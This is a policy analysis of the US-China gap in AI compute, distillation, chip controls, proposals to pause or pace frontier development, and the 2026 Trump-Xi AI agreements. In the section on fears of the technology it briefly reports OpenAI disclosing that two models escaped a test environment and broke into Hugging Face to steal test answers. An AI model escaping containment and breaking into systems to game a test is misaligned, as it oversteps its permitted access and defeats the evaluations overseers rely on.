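*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has compute equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on the buildings from satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the buildings could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to judge which chips were probably inside. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger.

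The gap in new chips is even wider, so the gap in total compute will probably grow. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, with about a quarter as many chips and about a seventh of the performance per chip. Epoch AI attributes the low volume mostly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

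Chinese companies can use more computing power than Huawei's chips provide, because they also rent foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that overseas cloud services give them the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, and will give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's entire production in 2026 is about 880,000.

China is in a better position with customers who want a cheap model they can run themselves. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less to use than Anthropic's previous flagship and ranked above it in one popular comparison. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had argued in May that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed American ones, and that Chinese labs seemed to be giving up on openness. Kimi K3 counts against the prediction about openness. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore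 Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, but American technology companies strongly resisted. That suggests some of those companies want to keep using the models, though it doesn't show how many.

### What moves the gap

One way to catch up is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It also cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" that the country's labs depend on. Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation helps. Scaling01 found that Chinese progress began to outpace American progress between August and October 2025, which would fit a rise in distillation. But it is also easier to repeat an advance than to make it first,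 and some labs may have concentrated on the skills that popular indexes test.

Chinese labs get access to American chips in several ways. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which they can do because American law covers chip sales but not remote access.

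Licensed sales could matter even more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. So far both governments have limited this trade. According to Tom's Hardware, export rules let Chinese customers use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

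Open-weight releases spread knowledge to everyone, including other Chinese labs, and a government can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

The strongest reason to expect the lead to widen is that AI is doing more of the work of building AI. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code added to the company's own software. Anthropic argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and so build models that do still more of the research. Parrack similarly argues that as AI improves, extra compute increasingly serves as extra researchers. If they are right, a nine-to-one advantage in chips will matter more in 2028 than it does now. However, Chinese labs also use American models in their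 own research, so they get some of the benefit.

Another reason is that public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, and it released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public on 9 June. Anyone who compared public models that spring would have missed more than three months of the American lead. Scaling01 projects that the leading Chinese labs will match Mythos Preview in late December, nearly nine months after its announcement.

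If both countries agreed to cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, the cap would affect each of these causes differently.

| Cause | Effect on the American lead | What a training cap would do |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Narrows it | Leave small training runs alone, but halt the supply of stronger models to copy |
| Open-weight models | Narrow it | Nothing about those already released |
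| Smuggled, licensed or rented chips | Narrow it | Restrict their use, but not their accumulation |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Probably widens it | Little, unless the cap also covers research |
| Unreleased American models | Widen it | Stop larger new ones, but leave the existing ones |

By itself, a cap on training would be a poor way to lock in the American lead. It would stop American labs from using their extra chips to train larger models, while Chinese labs could keep learning from existing models. A leader that wanted to preserve its advantage would also need to control chips and restrict access to its models, and if those controls worked well enough, it might see little need for the cap.

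### What American leaders say they expect

Anthropic comes close to this view. Its *2028* describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese labs nearly catch up. Anthropic says that acting now may "lock in" the larger lead, but by denying China what it needs rather than by agreeing limits with it. The company treats American decline as something policy can prevent.

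Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A declining leader would be in more of a hurry to reach a deal. The Cold War gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's timing, since the Soviet Union refused a freeze while it was far behind and made a deal once it had caught up. Anthropic's other argument for a large lead is that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

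The Trump administration talks about AI in terms of dominance. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was predicting China's behaviour and arguing against stopping alone, so the remark doesn't show whether he expects the American lead to shrink if both countries carry on. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that favours talks, points out that it could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American calculation or that the administration might not want to pause in any case.

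The administration has sometimes held back American companies without asking China to do the same. In June it applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, which led the company to withdraw them for several weeks, and it had OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages. Its system for reviewing new releases exempted Chinese open-weight models. These measures delayed the release of models but not their training, so they are a weak test of Bessent's claim. Still, officials probably would not have imposed them if they thought that any delay would give China the lead.

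Parrack disputes the claim. He thinks the important American advantage is in compute, not the few months between American and Chinese models, so the United States could slow down without weakening its position much. He considers three ways this might go wrong. China might pool its compute while American companies can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling seems a serious problem. If four American companies split a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 2.25 times the compute of a single Chinese project.

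Anthropic thinks the United States can extend its lead, Bessent thinks it has to keep racing, and Parrack thinks its main advantage is safe enough to allow a slowdown. One would not expect these statements from a declining leader, but private forecasts might be gloomier, as Nixon's were in 1969.

### Fear of decline or fear of the technology

Many people at the leading companies nevertheless want the ability to slow down. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, provided that leading labs in several countries acted together and could verify that the others had stopped. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI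 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them, but it doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

Its stated concern is that AI systems will start to design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he had discussed "the need to pace it" with the White House. One OpenAI employee who signed compared the coming acceleration to a runaway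 nuclear chain reaction.

The timing doesn't show what the motive was, because Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 five days before the disclosure. Within a week, people at American labs had new reasons to fear both losing control of AI and losing their lead. Anthropic's proposal is more useful evidence. Fear of falling behind explains it poorly, because it came six weeks before Kimi K3 and three weeks after Anthropic had written that the compute gap appeared to be widening.

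The scope of the proposals also suggests that they are not an attempt to lock in an advantage. A leader with that aim can be expected to try to keep its strongest area out of an agreement, as the United States did with multiple warheads in 1972. "Pacing the Frontier" asks for tools to slow *automated* AI development, which is where extra compute helps American labs most. Fear of decline is, however, among the reasons companies give for not slowing down alone, since each believes that a rival in the United States or China would take its place.

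After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models, though they largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic then said that the industry should adopt a verifiable way to pace development "as soon as possible". By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made further commitments, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. The short pauses are good evidence that the companies took the incidents seriously, but they don't show whether a company would accept a long limit that let its competitors catch up.

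### The charge of self-interest

The argument about declining leaders can also be made about companies. A leading company might want limits because they would stop competitors from catching up. Critics often call this *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a detailed case against Anthropic. On 1 June, three days before it called for a way to pause, the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Investors had just valued it at $965 billion, while CAISI (2026) gives a market value of about $65 billion in July for Z.ai, the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares. The Fudan researchers argue that evidence of danger is also evidence of technical skill, which is useful to a company about to sell shares. They note that Amodei did not sign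 a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and that Anthropic released two advanced models five days after its own proposal.

They also collect criticism from Americans. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. The analyst Holger Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition or slow its rivals while it developed further. Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

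The charge is somewhat persuasive. A company that doubts everyone else will stop gives up little by offering to stop if they do. A $965 billion company could also meet rules requiring expensive testing and inspections more easily than a new one could. The researchers think a global pause would be almost impossible to verify or enforce, and if Anthropic privately agreed, its proposal could improve its reputation without Anthropic giving anything up.

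Anthropic was an unlikely company to want a freeze in June 2026. By scaling01's estimate, its models were improving faster than those of OpenAI, Z.ai or Moonshot, whether or not Mythos Preview is counted. A company that is extending its lead loses more from a freeze than its slower competitors do. Share buyers may also dislike a proposal to stop building the company's main product, although they might discount it as unlikely.

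Support from competitors is harder to interpret. Altman changed his position within months and said OpenAI had helped shape the language of "Pacing the Frontier". This counts against the idea that only Anthropic stood to gain, but it fits the idea of a cartel fairly well, since every established lab would benefit if limits kept newcomers out. The same doubt applies to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

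Fudan's researchers have their own national interest in this dispute. They warn that states could use companies' proposals for a pause as tools of geopolitical competition, and they point out that Anthropic helps American intelligence agencies with offensive cyber operations while calling for restraint. A Chinese official who has read Anthropic's plan for a 12-to-24-month lead could reasonably suspect that its proposed pause is another way to get that lead.

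The terms of an actual proposal would be better evidence of a company's motives than the company's timing. A lab that mainly fears the technology should accept rules that bind the largest developers first, exempt small ones and cover its own automated research. A lab that wants protection from competition will prefer licensing rules that cost every developer the same, and will want to keep building in private.

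### Limits from a growing lead

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leader might accept limits even while pulling ahead, to reassure rivals that might otherwise attack.

This is Powell's model of preventive war with the roles reversed, because the follower expects a worse balance later. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides dispute, and the follower's chance of winning is about to fall from 40 percent to 10. A patient follower would attack, because the drop in its chance of winning times the share that survives the war (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) is more than the share destroyed (0.2). If the leader accepted a limit that let the follower's chance fall only to 20 percent, the product would be 0.16 and the follower would do better to keep the peace.

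A war between nuclear powers would destroy far more than a fifth of what was at stake, which makes this motive weak. Sabotage would destroy less. If a follower could stop the leader's progress by damaging data centres, and the damage and any retaliation destroyed only 5 percent of what was at stake, an expected fall of about six percentage points would be enough to justify it. But sabotage might only delay the leader, which would make it worth less.

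Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of a large lead, and describes an overwhelming American advantage in AI as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Both views could be right, since the prospect of such an advantage might provoke an attack in the months before it exists, and the advantage itself might deter one afterward.

Restraint of this kind is hard to prove. A rival can't see what a lab has built but not released, and a promise not to exploit a large lead runs into the commitment problem, because the leader could later break it. To convince a rival, the leader would have to limit something outsiders can check, such as the size of its data centres or the number of chips it uses for training. It would also have to accept limits in the area where it is gaining fastest, since a promise to stop where it is already losing would not reassure a rival.

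## What China would gain from limits on AI, and the terms proposed

China is behind in frontier AI and would still be in second place if a limit took effect soon. The Chinese government has long asked the United States for talks on AI safety, but it might want talks without wanting limits. Chinese officials also have reasons to distrust an agreement proposed by the country in the lead.

### How Chinese officials see arms control

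Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, reports in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading strategists in China's armed forces call arms control a "struggle" in which the strongest countries try to stay ahead. He says they also believe that the Soviet Union hastened its own decline by making concessions to the United States in arms talks.

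An American visitor to Beijing recounts a similar exchange in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The visitor remarked that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, and was told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The one-sided START I treaty gives this view some support. But Soviet concessions grew as the Soviet economy failed, so they look more like a result of Soviet decline than a cause of it.

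China also experienced lock-in from the 1963 test ban, and it signed a ban on all nuclear tests only after it had finished its own testing.

McGuire wants Washington to put more pressure on Beijing, and he may have chosen the Chinese writers who best support his case. A government that shares their views could still favour rules that restrain the leading power, as China often has, but it would be wary of rules that lock in its current rank.

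President Xi Jinping's public statements are much friendlier. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to guard against the dangers of AI and keep it under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he had made the same appeal at the White House in September, when Trump was resisting curbs. But keeping AI under human control needn't mean building less of it, since a country could double its data centres every year and still say that people were in charge of them.

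### Which reasons to sign apply

China would have reason to want a freeze if its leaders believed that AI will soon speed up AI development, because American labs have far more chips to run it on. But McGuire thinks China's leaders believe they can close the present gap.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposals, gives reasons for Chinese leaders' confidence. China leads the United States in making electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and many other things, and it generates more electricity. Its author isn't sure whether the American lead in AI will grow, whether an eight-month lead would let the United States dominate everything else, or whether Chinese leaders would recognise the danger if it did. A rising country would be hard to persuade that it needs an extremely invasive agreement to avoid its own downfall.

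The same industries may give China another reason to sign. A cap on training frontier models would leave it free to improve its chips, build power stations and use existing models in its factories. If Chinese leaders think that using AI widely matters more than having the best model, a cap would mostly restrict them where they are already behind. Japan's navy took similar advantage of the 1922 treaty by building up its cruisers. A cap that also covered chips would suit China less well.

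The United States could also offer China something in return for signing, most obviously easier access to American chips. When the two governments held their only AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks. China sent diplomats who complained about export controls, according to McGuire. He takes this as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to obtain technology. But a follower that was willing to make a deal would also be expected to say what it wanted in return.

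What China would want in return for accepting limits may be changing. It can buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that it had ordered few because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Permission to buy more H200s would therefore be a weak inducement. Chinese companies might place more value on the right to rent better chips abroad, especially since the US Commerce Department restricted such rentals that month.

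Finally, China might fear the race itself. Xi's appeals are some evidence that it does, though a follower that only wanted the leader to slow down would make the same appeals. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind than about dangerous models, partly because they never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans and Soviets signed their hotline agreement and the test ban within nine months of that crisis.

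McGuire thinks both countries want to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. An agreement to keep that ability out of released models would hardly affect who is ahead, so it avoids the main difficulty. For a broader limit, chip access and the freedom to advance in other areas seem to be more dependable reasons for China to sign, because neither requires Chinese leaders to change their minds about the technology.

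### Who would keep what

McGuire thinks the United States should wait to seek an agreement until it has closed the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips. He thinks closing them could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then have reason to fear American AI, and would probably welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on it. In the meantime the two governments could hold narrow talks on safety, with export controls off the agenda.

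He says little about why the United States would accept limits on its own AI once it had such a lead. After two years of widening the gap, the US government might well prefer to continue, and Chinese officials could foresee this.

The Soviet refusals of the early Cold War are also evidence against waiting until the follower is far behind. McGuire could answer that the Soviets refused because they could catch up, whereas chip controls would stop China from catching up. His strategy would then resemble the American approach to START I, in which a struggling rival conceded point after point. But Chinese strategists already cite START I as a warning, so the strategy might only make them more determined to hold out.

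Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) say in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on pacing AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would give up the throttling in exchange for pacing.

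A threat makes refusal less attractive, as the sanction does in Verdier's model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the earlier example, a threat that lowered the value of racing by two points would have led the follower to accept a freeze.

It is hard to make both the threat of throttling and the promise to lift it believable. Chip controls could be the means, but McGuire wants to tighten them whatever China does. A Chinese negotiator who expected his view to win in Washington would see no point in making concessions to have them removed.

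The AI Futures Project's Plan A offers China much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. The United States and China would ban the rapid progress that could come from AI doing its own research, aiming to reach superintelligence around 2040 instead of within a few years. Companies would publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres, but conversations with customers would stay private. Companies in other countries would then catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he thinks it dangerous for a few firms or one government to control the best AI.

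He also sees that a long slowdown would make a later race faster. If the deal collapsed after several years, both countries might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as when they signed. In Gan's model, the same growth shortens the time a leader has to respond. Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if it collapses. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new sites, or each could build its new sites where the other can easily reach them, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

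Under these terms, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms and could not get it back, because Chinese researchers would remember what they had read. Its lead in chips might survive if the deal broke down, since destroying the newer data centres would leave both countries with roughly the compute they had before. But the switches would help only after someone noticed a violation, so a country that cheated in secret could use its new chips until then.

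| Proposal | What the United States keeps | What China gets | Why China might agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | A lead of 18 to 24 months | Modest limits on American AI | It fears a much stronger rival |
| Goldstein and Salib | The option of throttling if China refuses | A deal that doesn't make second place permanent | It wants to avoid the throttling |
| Plan A | Its older chips, if the deal breaks down | American research and time to catch up | It fears being left behind |

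Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Gan's main example partly supports him. In it, the follower needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so the United States would lose some of its lead by acting first, but not all of it at once.

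### Friedman's objection

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that no version of this bargain can please both governments. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but they are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better verification can't solve this, because it only establishes whether a country is keeping an agreement and doesn't make the terms more acceptable to either side.

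He also rejects the idea that China will agree to limits once it understands superintelligence. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international body that could examine their research and restrict their armed forces. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security.

In the terms of the earlier worked example, Friedman is saying that no deal is acceptable to both governments. That follows only if they care so much about relative strength that avoiding the costs and dangers of racing wouldn't make up for a worse share. He gives good reasons to think they care about it a great deal, but he doesn't show that the costs of racing are small. If both governments seriously feared disaster, some deals would become acceptable even if neither government became less competitive.

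The two countries might also value the parts of a bargain differently. An exchange like the 1922 limit on Pacific bases would give China something it values highly and the United States can spare. American algorithms are a poor candidate if Washington thinks its lead depends on them, but a better one if Parrack is right that the important advantage is in chips.

In reply to the critique, one of Plan A's authors argued that a country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the country in front. If China were catching up, it would want a deal less, but the United States would want one more. This is sensible, but it explains only why one government at a time might want a deal, and a deal needs both. Both could want one at the same time only if each feared losing ground in something, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972.

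According to the critique, Plan A's method of enforcement also lacks a procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes an advance in 2031 that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban. Each country would have given the other the power to wreck much of its economy without first agreeing on how to handle such a dispute.

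China might even gain from using that power if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether a training run was dangerous enough to justify destroying data centres.

Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres tempt each side to act first, unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack and hit back. This seems only partly right. If each country holds its own switch, destroying the rival's data centres doesn't disable the rival's switch, so the attacker should expect to lose its own data centres too. The temptation is stronger where soldiers would have to seize or bomb a site, because a quick attack might succeed before the other side could respond.

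Friedman suggests starting with smaller steps: crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, limited access to declared civilian data centres, and some export-control relief that either side could reverse. These steps would change the balance much less than Plan A, which should make them easier to accept, but most of the race would continue.

### When stopping is in a country's own interest

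Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much two rivals would have to fear losing control of superintelligence before stopping served their own interests. Each country either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of what it has built. The payoffs are:

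- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − *W* for losing to a rival that stays in control, where *W* is the winner's advantage
- −*C* for both countries if the winner loses control

Suppose the rivals are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. If both pause, each has half a chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. With the paper's lower setting for uncertainty, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82 percent. Racing is then worth

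0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This falls below 0.5 when *C* is more than about 1.6. So a country will match its rival's pause if the gap in value between a safe defeat and losing control is more than about 1.6 times the gap between victory and a safe defeat. If racing carried only a 5 percent risk, and gave a correspondingly smaller head start, the threshold would be about 2.9.

For unequal rivals, let *q* be the other country's chance of winning when both behave the same way. With a 15 percent risk, a country will match a pause if

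*C* ≥ 5.18*Wq* − 1

It will pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ 19.73*Wq* − 1

The table applies these formulas to leads of different sizes, again with a winner that takes everything.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | *C* at which the leader matches a pause | *C* at which the follower matches a pause | *C* at which the leader pauses alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
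| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | Any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 |

If the cost is between 1.6 and 8.9, evenly matched countries will each pause if they expect the other to pause and race if they expect it to race, so the outcome depends on trust. Bessent's claim that America can't pause because China won't would describe a country stuck in the worse outcome, where both race. Above 8.9, both countries pause whatever they expect of each other.

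When the lead is large, the leader is much more willing to pause than the follower. If both governments in the bottom row put the cost at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower will probably lose if both are careful, so racing recklessly is its only good chance of winning.

This conflicts with McGuire's expectation that a wider gap would make China more willing to deal, and with the claim by Plan A's author that the side falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. But the limits they have in mind differ from the model's pause, which makes both countries work more carefully but still ends with one of them winning, usually the leader. A follower might be much keener on a limit that stopped the leader from winning or gave the follower time to catch up.

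Whether the follower would match a pause also depends heavily on what happens to the loser. If a safe defeat were worth 0.6 instead of nothing, the follower in the bottom row would match a pause at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 3.6. A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore do more to persuade the follower than a large rise in fear. In the model, treating the loser better takes nothing from the winner, but in practice the winner would have to give something up and keep its word once it was far stronger.

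Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, so a pause may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. This is reasonable evidence about opinion in the West, but much weaker evidence about the Chinese leadership, whose fear would matter most in a lopsided race. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

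The model also assumes that both countries have the same estimate of *C* and choose only once. If American leaders thought the cost was 5 and Chinese leaders thought it was 1, China would race in every row of the table. The two governments could exchange evidence about dangerous incidents without agreeing on any limits, and this might bring their estimates closer together.

### What the two governments have agreed

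Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". By July, the two governments were planning talks on the risks of frontier models before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

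After that visit, both governments published what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes both in nearly the same words, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

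The American and Chinese accounts differ on small points. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange is due in November according to the Chinese list, and by November according to the American fact sheet. An agreement to limit training runs would need much more careful drafting.

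The commitments are modest. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Center for American Progress had hoped the September talks would establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, which would have helped to determine when to use the channel.

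Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The written record of this meeting is less detailed, and officials have described more than it contains. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gave no terms. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' positions that day as far apart.

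The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement. It records human control of AI only as something Xi called for, though it does record a joint decision to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

| Subject | Written record | Officials' or press accounts |
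|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' lists, September | |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' lists, September | |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi's appeal, in China's account of November | |
| People involved in military decisions | Absent from China's account | Bessent, November |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Absent from China's account | Press reports, November |

Bessent first described the military agreement as covering "any military decisions", and later said that no "major military operation" would start without a human involved. The first version would restrict drones, air defences and much else, while the second would restrict very little, since few governments would want a machine to start a war.

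In 2024 the two countries agreed that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only area in which both would give up the advantages of AI. If Bessent's broader version is accurate and both sides keep to it, that prediction was wrong. Neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance, and Vaynman and Volpe's work suggests that checking would require inspections that armed forces won't accept.

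So far the United States has combined talks with pressure, much as McGuire recommended. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as caught between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and predicts a middle course. That could leave the United States with controls too loose to widen its lead much but too politically sensitive to trade away.

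Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither the September lists nor China's account of the Shenzhen meeting limits what either country may build or train.
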